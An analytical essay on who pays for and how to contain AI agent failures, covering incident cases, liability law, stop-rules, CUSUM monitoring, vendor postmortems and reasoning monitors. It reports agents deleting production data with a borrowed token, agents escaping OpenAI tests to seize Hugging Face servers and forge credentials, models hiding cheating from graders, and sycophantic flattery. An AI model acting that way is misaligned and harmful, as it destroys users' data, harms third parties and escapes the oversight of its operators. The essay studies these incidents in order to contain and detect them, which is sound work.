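The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a way to do it, and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. A single request to Railway took nine seconds and deleted the volume with the live data and the backups stored alongside it. When customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they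 were.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane blamed two suppliers. Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive actions did not work. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, kept backups in the same place as the data, and had issued a token that could do anything. Crane left Anthropic's responsibility for a later article and said he had contacted lawyers.

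Mahmoud Abdelwahab disagreed for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's system had treated it like any other request. Crane had written that tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit them to one workspace or project, but admitted that Railway had not made this option obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much power. Crane was still partly right, because even the narrower tokens are not limited by type of action, so a token for managing domains could apparently still delete data.

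Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part when it reported on the incident, after Railway had recovered the data. When Crane asked the agent why it had acted, it produced a "confession", which he treated as evidence against Cursor. The confession is weak evidence about the cause, as is any model's account of itself. Its list of the rules the agent had broken is more useful, because Crane could check those rules against Cursor's documents and his own settings.

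Each side identified a real cause. If the token had had narrower permissions, Railway would have refused the request, and if Railway had delayed deletions, Crane could have cancelled this one. The deletion would not have happened if the agent had asked first. A court could spend a long time ranking these failures, but Railway did not have to wait for that to make repairs. Within days it restored the database from separate disaster backups and gave deletions through its programming interface the same 48-hour delay its website already had.

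The case supports the idea that whoever can repair the damage should do so before anyone settles the blame. But Railway had no duty to act, and more than 30 hours after the deletion it could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. By then he was appealing to its chief executive in public posts. A contract with a deadline for an answer would have served him better. The rental firms, which had done nothing wrong, spent Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records. The EU directive would give them no claim for this because they are businesses that lost business data.

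### Harm without a defective component

Critics of liability rules point out that an AI product can cause harm even when every component works as designed. In the warranty example, month-first and day-first dates are both valid formats. If every company behaved reasonably, the victim recovers nothing under fault liability.

The product liability directive addresses this fairly well. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it. A court can therefore find the retailer's agent defective as a whole even if tests of each part find nothing wrong, and the company that put its name on the agent is liable.

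Strict liability must attach to a product or an activity, so it depends on someone having assembled the whole system. Suppose a hundred shops' pricing agents react to one another and push up the price of heaters in a cold week. Each agent did what its owner wanted, and the combination was just a market, which no company designed or sold as a product. Regulation or a common fund might help the customers, but a claim against one shop would be arbitrary.

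### Small deployers

Placing liability on the deployer is convenient for victims because they know its name. But a shop that owes $840,000, most of it for its suppliers' mistakes, may go bankrupt, and then the victim does not get her money. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the fire case, that was probably the harness maker, because it only needed to read a release note.

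A reasonable compromise is for the deployer to pay the victim and for the law to protect the deployer's right to recover the money from the supplier at fault. The EU directive leaves such claims to national law, except that a manufacturer that has agreed to waive its claim against a small software supplier cannot bring one after an accident. This protects start-ups from ruin but leaves the loss with the manufacturer, which may also be small.

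Insurance could spread the risk, as it does for drivers, who must carry it in most countries, but insurance for AI may be hard to buy. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A law that makes small deployers pay first should therefore also require their suppliers to carry a minimum level of insurance, or at least ban liability caps as low as a year's fees. Otherwise suppliers will have the least reason to prevent accidents, even though they are best able to do so.

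### Silence

Companies may also keep quiet if an honest account of a fault could expose them to a lawsuit. Amazon's handling of an outage in December 2025 suggests that liability is not the only reason for silence. The Financial Times reported the following February that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, make changes to a system, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Reuters' summary of that report said the outage lasted 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* noted that Amazon had written an internal report on the cause but never published it.

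Amazon said the cause was "user error" in configuring access controls, not AI, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It also denied the newspaper's claim that there had been a second outage. The two accounts of the first outage are compatible, because an engineer can give a tool too much access and the tool can then take a destructive action. Amazon had little reason to fear a lawsuit, because the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one region and, by Amazon's account, no customer enquired about it. It also had no supplier to argue with, because it had made the tool, ran the servers and employed the engineers. Amazon still explained the outage publicly only after the press did, which suggests that concern for reputation can be enough to keep a company quiet.

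The choice of liability rule can affect whether a company records warnings about its product. Under fault liability, an ignored warning is evidence of carelessness, so a company has good reason not to write one down. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not anyone warned it, so a written warning does it less harm. It still has a reason to hide that its product was involved. The EU directive weakens that reason a little, because the victim's three years to sue begin only when she knows, or should know, which company is responsible. A company that hides its part can therefore be sued for longer, normally up to ten years after the product reached the market.

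## The view that complex systems need fast containment more than explanation

Liability rules settle who pays for a harm, but they cannot stop an ongoing one. Many engineers who run large computer systems would focus on stopping it. They expect failures that nobody can explain quickly, so they want to be able to halt a harm before anyone knows its cause. The imaginary retailer did this on 31 March, when it took its agent off warranty questions 24 days before its engineers found the cause.

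### Complexity and coupling

The theory behind this view comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two cooling pumps stopped and the emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the emergency valves closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened and stuck. It appeared closed in the control room because the indicator light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. All four failures occurred within thirteen seconds, according to *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) written for a university course. The operators then cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do. This made things worse, and more than half of the core melted.

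Perrow notes in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article, that staff could easily have handled any one of these failures alone. The combination was dangerous because the plant was both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part quickly affects the next, with no slack to pause or try something else. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can understand its failures even when they cannot stop them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher. Perrow calls an accident "normal" when it arises from both features. Such accidents may be rare, but they are unavoidable in such a system.

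The warranty agent is complex in this sense, since a valid date format and a once-accurate tool description together produced wrongful refusals. It is also fairly loosely coupled, because the retailer could reverse a refusal weeks later. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left much less time to respond, since their takeover of its servers lasted under 13 hours. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* makes the general point that an agent can run several decisions together, so the chance to intervene may have passed before a person sees the result.

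Warnings often spread more slowly than faults. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back the cooling water after a relief valve stuck. Their reactor was running at about 9% of capacity and suffered no damage. Perrow recounts in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that an engineer at the manufacturer proposed warning every plant with the same equipment, but the memo stalled between departments until after Three Mile Island. The plants were only loosely connected to each other, although the parts within each one were tightly coupled. The AI supply chain in the warranty example has the same weakness. The new date format changed the agent's answers within seconds, but the release note about it never reached anyone who would have acted on it.

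Perrow did not think faster warnings would solve this, because they would overwhelm operators. He concluded that society should abandon or redesign systems whose accidents could kill hundreds of people. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider this too pessimistic. They say that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity, and that designers can also remove hazards or loosen the coupling. For example, air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it causes a collision. Their example of lifeboats illustrates the case for containment, since a ship's designers can provide them without predicting every way the ship might sink.

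The July intrusion would probably not count as a normal accident by Perrow's standard. He reserves the term for cases where nobody did anything seriously wrong, and he excludes Chernobyl and Bhopal because they involved large, avoidable mistakes. OpenAI had three warnings, so people who blame its managers can cite Perrow too.

The physician Richard Cook doubts explanations more than Perrow does. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, he argues that a catastrophe needs several small faults, none sufficient alone, and that naming one "root cause" satisfies a social need for blame. He also thinks that repairs after an accident usually add complexity and coupling. His argument is a good reason for investigators not to stop at the first fault they find, but a weaker reason not to look for causes at all, since the retailer's engineers found both halves of the date conflict and could correct either.

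### AI agents as first responders

If harm spreads faster than people can respond, an obvious idea is to automate the response. Boris Tane, who founded a company on this premise, proposes that AI agents answer alerts first and call a person only when they are stuck. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects that some teams will do this and that it will work in many cases.

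Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, worries about the remaining cases. A controller for a system that can get into many states must itself be complex, which makes it hard to predict. One day, he argues, agents will try to repair a fault they do not understand and make it worse. People will join late and have to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents are still making more. He takes the July intrusion as evidence that agents pursue goals in ways no human colleague would. *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026), an earlier post on his blog Surfing Complexity, adds that a single agent can fixate on a wrong diagnosis, so responders need colleagues who will question it.

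Aviation provides some support for Hochstein's prediction. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a study of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Automated systems sometimes overruled crews who were trying to recover, or hid the misbehaviour of other automated systems. Some false alerts prompted crews to do the wrong thing. Since every flight in the sample had run into trouble, the study cannot show how often automation kept a flight safe.

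Google's *AI in SRE* describes one agent system that reasons about an incident and a separate system that carries out actions on live services. This separation lets engineers limit what the agent does. A sensible limit would let the agent take only easily reversible steps on its own, such as pausing a queue, and require approval before it deletes data or creates new credentials.

### How each containment method works

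Engineers already stop many faults without repairing their causes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined severe incidents at Microsoft. Code bugs caused 21.5% of them, but engineers ended only 7.6% of all incidents by changing code. They ended 15.2% by returning to an earlier version and 22.4% with improvised measures, sometimes because they did not yet know the cause. In Microsoft's other cloud services, improvised measures ended 54.7% of incidents. The AI incidents also took about 70% longer on average to bring under control than incidents in those services.

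**Rollback** replaces a faulty version with an earlier one. The company must have kept the earlier version, and that version must still work with the rest of the system. Rolling back the warranty agent would not have helped, because the change was in the tool provider's lookup. Rollback also does not undo what the faulty version has already done, such as refusing a repair.

**Revoking credentials** makes services reject an agent's next request, but some access tokens keep working until they expire because services accept them without checking with the issuer. Revocation also does not recover data the agent has already copied. An agent that holds the key used to sign tokens can make new ones, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July. According to OpenAI, this meant the agents could return without keeping a hidden program on the server. Responders have to replace the signing key as well as the tokens.

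**A rate limit** caps the number of actions in a given period. In one incident that Chen and colleagues describe, Microsoft's engineers slowed requests from a single customer that were overloading a service. A rate limit keeps the service running, but it only slows any harm. It would not have protected PocketOS's database, which disappeared after a single request.

**A circuit breaker** is software that blocks calls to a component after too many have failed. After a pause, it lets a trial call through and restores the connection if that call succeeds. An ordinary breaker would have missed the date fault because every lookup technically succeeded. The retailer would have needed one that monitored outcomes, such as a sudden rise in refusals. Even then, a trial call about a dishwasher bought on the 25th of a month would have succeeded, and the breaker would have reconnected the faulty agent.

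**Isolation** cuts a component's connections but leaves it running, which lets investigators study it. A single connection left open on purpose can defeat the isolation, as the one to OpenAI's package server did. An isolated agent can also keep damaging anything inside the isolated area.

A full shutdown stops the healthy functions along with the faulty ones and destroys any evidence held only in memory, so responders should copy what they can first. When OpenAI took its package server offline on 5 July, it kept the server's stored files.

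### What keeps going after a stop

A nuclear reactor must be cooled for days after the chain reaction ends because its waste products keep releasing heat. An AI system can also keep causing harm after someone switches off the part that started it.

Suppose the retailer switches off its warranty agent at noon. It can do this immediately, but the harness maker may be running a second copy for the retailer's telephone line, and the retailer has to ask the harness maker to find it. The retailer also has to ask a mailing company to hold that morning's refusals, which are queued to go out in the evening. Some customers have already paid for repairs that the retailer owed them, so it must search its own records for the customers who need refunds.

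On 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and began rebuilding the compromised servers. OpenAI also shut down the main research model and its descendants, moved the saved versions of that model family into restricted storage, and removed the available copies from their original locations. A company can do this faster if it keeps an inventory of its models' copies and descendants.

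### When to stop

Perrow imagines operators reasoning, "If we shut down for every little thing". They have a point, because most alarms are false and stopping costs money. A simple rule is to stop when the expected harm during diagnosis exceeds the cost of stopping:

p × h × t > C

Here p is the probability that the alert is real, h is the harm per hour if it is, t is the number of hours diagnosis takes, and C is the cost of stopping.

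A hypothetical agent pays refunds for a large online marketplace. An alert suggests that it is paying fraudsters, and the alert has a 5% chance of being real. If it is real, the marketplace loses $200,000 an hour. Diagnosis takes ten hours, so leaving the agent running during that time has an expected cost of 5% of $2 million, or $100,000. Stopping refunds for the same ten hours costs $30,000, so the marketplace should stop the agent before diagnosing the problem. With these figures, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1.5%, which is $30,000 divided by $2 million.

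| Chance that the alert is real | Expected harm during diagnosis | Cost of stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $30,000 | Keep running |
| 1.5% | $30,000 | $30,000 | Either |
| 5% | $100,000 | $30,000 | Stop |
| 20% | $400,000 | $30,000 | Stop |

At 5%, nineteen out of twenty stops will be false alarms, and the staff will feel they are shutting down too often. The twenty stops together cost $600,000, but on average one of them prevents a $2 million loss.

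The calculation assumes that stopping prevents all the harm. If it prevents only half because of queued payments, the threshold doubles to 3%. The calculation also assumes that nobody learns anything until the ten hours are over, but a quick check might be enough. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts allows for one. For the marketplace, waiting half an hour adds $5,000 of expected harm. A half-hour check is still better than stopping at once if it has more than about an 18% chance of settling whether the alert is real, and if the marketplace stops the agent whenever the check is inconclusive. Without a firm deadline, the check can easily turn into the ten-hour diagnosis.

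The numbers will usually be guesses, but a company applying the rule only needs to know which side of the threshold they fall on. Companies are more likely to go wrong by leaving out other people's losses. Stopping the ExploitGym run on 27 June would have delayed OpenAI's test, but Hugging Face suffered much of the harm that followed. The disruption also depends on who stops the system. The retailer can send warranty questions to its staff, but if the model's developer withdrew the model, it would cut off thousands of unrelated customers. The company that can stop the harm with the least disruption should normally act first, and the others need a way to reach it at any hour.

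### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update is an example of containment before explanation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the signals before release. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), but no test before release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call".

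The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem but did not remove it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The old version was back about four days after the release finished and two days after OpenAI recognised the problem.

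OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on Tuesday 29 April, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May explained that OpenAI had started rewarding the model partly according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI still described this as an early assessment. If the company had waited for that assessment before acting, users would have had the faulty version for several more days.

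Conditions for the rollback were unusually favourable because OpenAI controlled the model, the servers and the application, and still had the previous version. But the rollback could not undo earlier conversations. The product had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI acknowledged that the update had fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It did not report how many users had acted on the model's responses.

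The later explanation was useful too, because restoring the old version would not have prevented the next update from having the same fault. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a launch.

### Recurring faults, harmful shutdowns and restarts

A company that is good at containing failures may never remove their cause. In early July 2026, OpenAI contained the takeover of its package server, but agents escaped through a different flaw the day after it resumed the tests. The model still had the persistence it had learned in training, and the test still included tasks it could not solve. Similarly, the clerk who corrected a wrongful warranty refusal on 9 March contained the harm for one customer but left the fault in place for everyone else. One remedy is to require a full investigation whenever staff have to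 contain the same kind of failure twice.

Shutdowns can do harm as well. In 1980 a janitor's shirt caught on a circuit-breaker handle at the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia and triggered an automatic shutdown. According to *Book Review*, the shutdown cost consumers several hundred thousand dollars. Losing an AI system that watches for intruders or helps to sort emergency patients could be worse than tolerating a minor fault in it. Attackers can also take a service offline if they learn what triggers its automatic shutdown. Companies should therefore prepare a substitute, such as trained staff or an older version of the system. If a substitute cut the marketplace's cost of stopping from $30,000 to $10,000, stopping would be worthwhile even for an alert with a 0.5% chance of being real.

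Restarting a system requires evidence that the fault is gone, and the absence of visible problems is not enough. After the July intrusion, OpenAI decided on restarts separately for each workload, with restricted network access and extra monitoring. It did not automatically approve restarts even for its lower-risk cybersecurity tests.

If a fault affects 1% of requests at random, a hundred requests in a row will still all succeed 37% of the time, and it takes about 300 to bring that chance below 5%. Knowing the cause makes the test much shorter. An engineer who knows that the warranty agent confuses days and months can check it with a handful of purchases made in the first twelve days of a month, starting with the dishwasher from 1 December.

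## How quickly monitoring can detect a fault

Faults are slow to notice for the same statistical reason that repairs are slow to verify. An agent that answers wrongly 2% of the time when everything works will produce some complaints every day, so one more complaint is weak evidence of a fault. Companies need better measurement when the early signs are this weak, but when the signs are clear, as several were at OpenAI before July 2026, better measurement will not help unless somebody has the job of acting on them.

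Statisticians have worked out how soon a good monitor could detect a change in a failure rate, which can help to tell these cases apart. A company that took about that long had a weak signal, while one that took ten times as long either was not measuring or did not act on what it measured.

### The CUSUM detector

The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial quality control. Factories already used control charts, but these raised an alarm only when the latest measurement fell outside set limits. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) explains that ignoring earlier measurements can make small changes very slow to detect.

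Suppose a company scores each of its agent's responses as right or wrong. The failure rate is normally 2%, and the company wants to know if it rises to 3%. CUSUM keeps a running total of the evidence for the higher rate:

- A wrong answer adds ln(0.03/0.02), or 0.405, because wrong answers are one and a half times as likely at the higher rate.
- A right answer subtracts ln(0.98/0.97), or 0.010.
- If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero. Otherwise a long good spell could hide a later fault.
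- If the total passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

One wrong answer therefore counts for as much as about 40 right ones. While the failure rate is 2%, the total tends to fall and the reset keeps it near zero. Once the rate reaches 3%, the total rises by an average of 0.0022 per response. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily the data distinguish the new rate from the old one. With p₀ as the old rate and p₁ as the new one, it is:

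D = p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

The threshold determines how often the monitor raises a false alarm. For an average of at least N responses between false alarms, a threshold of ln(N) is high enough. The expected delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average rise:

delay ≈ ln(N) / D

At a rate of one false alarm per million responses, ln(N) is 13.8, and detection takes about 6,200 scored responses. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) reviews the proof that no detector can improve on this ratio when false alarms are very rare.

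A lower threshold detects a fault sooner but raises more false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give an example with a shift at observation 500 that is too small to notice by looking at the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112. Because of the logarithm in the formula, a company that accepts a hundred times as many false alarms, one per 10,000 responses instead of one per million, gets its warning only a third sooner.

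### Faults in part of the traffic

A fault may affect only one type of server or one version of an app. If the failure rate rises from 2% to 3% for a tenth of the traffic, the overall rate rises only to 2.1%. Each response then provides almost ninety times less evidence than if the fault affected all traffic, because the evidence is roughly proportional to the square of the change in the overall rate. Detection therefore takes about 550,000 responses.

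Monitoring the affected route separately is much faster. Detecting the fault still takes about 6,200 responses from that route, which arrive while the company handles 62,000 in total.

Monitoring ten routes separately need not increase the total number of false alarms, because each monitor receives only a tenth of the traffic. If each raises one false alarm per million responses on its own route, all ten together raise one per million responses overall. A company that wants fewer false alarms could make each monitor ten times stricter, which increases the detection delay to about 73,000 responses.

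| What the company monitors | Failure rate | Responses before detection (simple threshold) | Responses before detection (tuned threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, with the fault everywhere | 2% to 3% | 6,200 | 3,000 |
| All traffic, with the fault in a tenth of it | 2% to 2.1% | 550,000 | 96,000 |
| Ten routes separately | 2% to 3% on one route | 62,000 | 30,000 |
| Ten routes separately, each ten times stricter | 2% to 3% on one route | 73,000 | 41,000 |

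The simple threshold is more cautious than it needs to be. It guarantees at least a million responses between false alarms, but the real gap would be hundreds of times longer. A company can find a lower threshold by simulation, and the last column gives approximate delays for thresholds tuned this way. After tuning, separate monitoring is still about three times faster, compared with nine times before.

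The imaginary retailer's date fault was easier to detect than any of these. Suppose its agent answers 200 warranty questions a day and normally gets four wrong, and the fault adds six wrongful refusals a day. The failure rate rises from 2% to 5%, and even the simple threshold would raise an alarm after about 850 answers, or just over four days. The manager took 28 days to detect the fault because nobody was comparing the agent's answers with the receipts.

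The four-day figure assumes that staff check every answer. If they checked one in ten, the alarm would take about 42 days, longer than the manager needed. The retailer could detect the fault sooner by separately monitoring purchases from the first twelve days of each month, but only someone who already suspected the date format would think of that.

### Assumptions behind the estimates

Scoring is often the hardest part of monitoring, and scoring errors slow detection. Suppose an automatic grader misses half of all wrong answers and marks 2% of right ones as wrong. When the true failure rate rises from 2% to 3%, the measured rate rises only from 2.96% to 3.44%. With the simple threshold, detection then takes about 36,000 responses instead of 6,200.

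The formula also assumes that responses are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this is rarely true once a model is in use, because people adapt their questions to earlier answers and tools feed results back into the conversation. One confused conversation can produce a dozen related failures, and a monitor that counts each one separately will raise too many false alarms. Xie recommends scoring whole interactions and allowing for what came before.

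CUSUM in its basic form needs the exact rates before and after a change, and Wang and Xie warn that it loses accuracy when those rates are wrong. A company can run several detectors side by side, each tuned to a different size of fault, or estimate the new rate as data arrive. The old rate may also be unstable. According to *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), groups of agents drift as they interact, which makes a fixed baseline useless. A baseline that adapts to this drift can mistake a slowly growing fault for normal behavior.

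### Anthropic's two postmortems

Anthropic's two postmortems each covered three faults. The 2025 faults were in the infrastructure that runs its models, and all three overlapped in time. The 2026 faults were in the software around the models, mainly its coding agent, Claude Code, and the third began only after Anthropic had fixed the other two.

| Fault | Period | Days | Traffic affected | What obscured it |
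|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers set up for longer inputs | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Complaints resembled normal variation |
| Stray characters in responses | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 | Some requests to three models | Two other faults at the same time |
| Likeliest next word sometimes dropped | 26 August to 12 September 2025 | 17 | Some requests to two models, possibly a third | Behaviour changed with unrelated settings |
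| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 | Claude Code users who kept the default | Nothing, because Anthropic had announced it |
| Earlier reasoning discarded | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 | Sessions resumed after an hour's break | Two unrelated experiments |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 | Coding sessions with three models | Weeks of tests that showed no decline |

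The routing error of August 2025 affected only 0.8% of requests at first, which made it hard to detect. The postmortem does not give a failure rate for misrouted requests, so suppose that they failed 10% of the time instead of 2%. A monitor of all Sonnet 4 traffic with the simple threshold would then have needed about 1.3 million scored responses to detect the error at first, and about 3,900 once it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic has millions of users, so it would soon have had 1.3 million responses, but scoring that many would have been expensive.

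The fault consisted of short requests arriving at servers meant for long ones. Anthropic could have monitored for it more easily by counting those requests, which doesn't require judging any answers, but engineers have to think of such a check before the fault occurs.

On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped the same day, but Anthropic says its engineers did not immediately connect them to the change. The reports were also contradictory, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

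Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can still score well on a benchmark that checks only the final answer. The dropped-word fault was even harder to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the underlying bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

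Anthropic's understanding of the faults was still changing after the first repairs. On 9 September its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), described two faults. Three days later it listed another model as affected by the second. The fault that produced stray characters was not described until the postmortem of 17 September. By then the routing fix had reached Anthropic's own services and Google's, but was still being rolled out to Amazon's.

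Anthropic promised tests that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and continuous quality tests on its live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters and planned better tools for investigating complaints without giving engineers free access to conversations.

Most of these remedies would not have caught the faults of 2026, when the models and servers were working normally. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but its staff and tests could not reproduce the problems at first. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only when someone resumed an idle session, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Many employees were also using a different version than customers were.

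Anthropic's tests were too narrow to catch the problem with the instruction to write less. After complaints, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It immediately restored the old wording. It now plans to run the broader tests on every change to the prompt, release risky changes gradually and have more employees use the public version.

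The lower reasoning effort lasted longest, even though users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic had made the change deliberately, to stop long pauses that made the program seem frozen. After the complaints, it first tried to make the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days. Better statistics might have strengthened the users' case, but the delay came from a disagreement about whether speed was worth the loss of quality.

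An outsider, Stella Laurenzo, also measured the decline. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had become quicker to edit code and less likely to research it first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says her findings closely match the three causes, although the postmortem does not confirm all of her findings. Her method avoids one weakness of Anthropic's tests in 2025, because if an agent can recover from its mistakes, changes in how it works may show up before changes in its results.

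Other companies also depend on people to notice such faults. Chen and colleagues found that people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Of the AI incidents that monitors reported, 11.0% were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those that people reported, so complaints deserve more attention than they often get. But monitors' reports usually reached the right team first time and led to faster repairs. The data end in February 2024, when almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and monitoring may have improved since.

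### Tests for a silently changed model

A company that rents a model may not know when the supplier changes it. Such a change can look like a fault in the company's own software, so a test that shows whether the model has changed saves time.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) introduced a statistical test for whether a supplier's service matches a trusted copy of the model. The tester sends the same prompts to both and compares the overall pattern of responses, because models answer with some randomness and one odd answer means little. The test needs many queries, which makes continuous monitoring expensive.

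A cheaper method uses the probabilities that some services return with each word. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints (each gives access to one model from one supplier) over more than four months. The checks detected 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Almost all involved models with public weights, which users might have expected to stay the same. Two suppliers replied that they could not share details.

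Many services do not return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the first word of each response. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model usually gives the same first word every time. But for some prompts, two words are almost exactly tied as the most likely, and the model alternates between them. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the words stops appearing.

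The researchers find such prompts by sending random ones three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five prompts, and later send each prompt three more times to see whether the pattern of answers has changed. In tests on small models they had altered, this method scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks at that accuracy would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Model Equality Testing scored 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

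Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method does not work everywhere because it needs suitable prompts, which the researchers found for 78% of 131 endpoints in a separate search.

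*API-TAIL* (2026) uses ordinary prompts and a single response to each. It calculates how probable the responses would be under the model the supplier claims to be running, and counts how often they are unusually improbable. It first adjusts for the randomness setting and allows for legitimate differences between servers, which can change the output even when the model is the same. Whoever runs the test needs a copy of the claimed model, so a customer cannot use the test on a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

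These tests don't show whether a change is harmful, and they could easily miss an intermittent fault. Chauvin and colleagues' method sends 15 queries per check. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, at most 12% of such checks would have included a misrouted query. In 2026 the tests would have found nothing, because the model Anthropic supplied to other companies had not changed. A negative result would still have been useful to the retailer, because it would have pointed the engineers away from the model and towards the software around it.

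### Monitors of reasoning and internal activity

Counting failures is a poor way to detect an agent breaking into another company, because the first successful break-in may be a disaster. A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning might catch the plan before the agent acts. Written reasoning can be an unreliable record of what a model is doing, but the July agents' reasoning disclosed their actions fairly openly. OpenAI found that when models tried to hide their cheating from the automatic graders, they described it very explicitly in their reasoning.

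OpenAI has replayed parts of the July incident through two systems. One is the reasoning monitor that OpenAI estimates would have given more than a day's warning of the break-in. The other is the "auto-review" mode in Codex, its coding agent, in which a second model examines actions that need special permission before the agent takes them. The second model either blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI tested.

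This is encouraging, because a reviewer needs to stop only one essential step to interrupt an attack. But OpenAI's report does not give a false-alarm rate for either result, so it is impossible to know how useful the systems would have been, since a monitor that flagged every action would also catch the attack in a replay.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents, ten of them dangerous, and its monitor catches nine of the ten.

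| Harmless runs that the monitor flags | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 47% |

In the first row, staff would have to investigate more than a hundred alarms to find each dangerous agent, which would soon cause alarm fatigue. In the last row, about half the alarms would be real. Replaying only the dangerous runs would give the same result in all three cases.

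False alarms also accumulate during long tasks. If a reviewer wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, an agent that takes a thousand harmless actions has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. In ordinary use, a person can approve the flagged action and let the agent continue, but in a test with thousands of unattended agents, the system would have to block the action or stop the run. A fair estimate of the false-alarm rate must also come from similar work, which for ExploitGym means other hacking tests. A monitor that rarely interrupts office work might still flag every legitimate hacking exercise.

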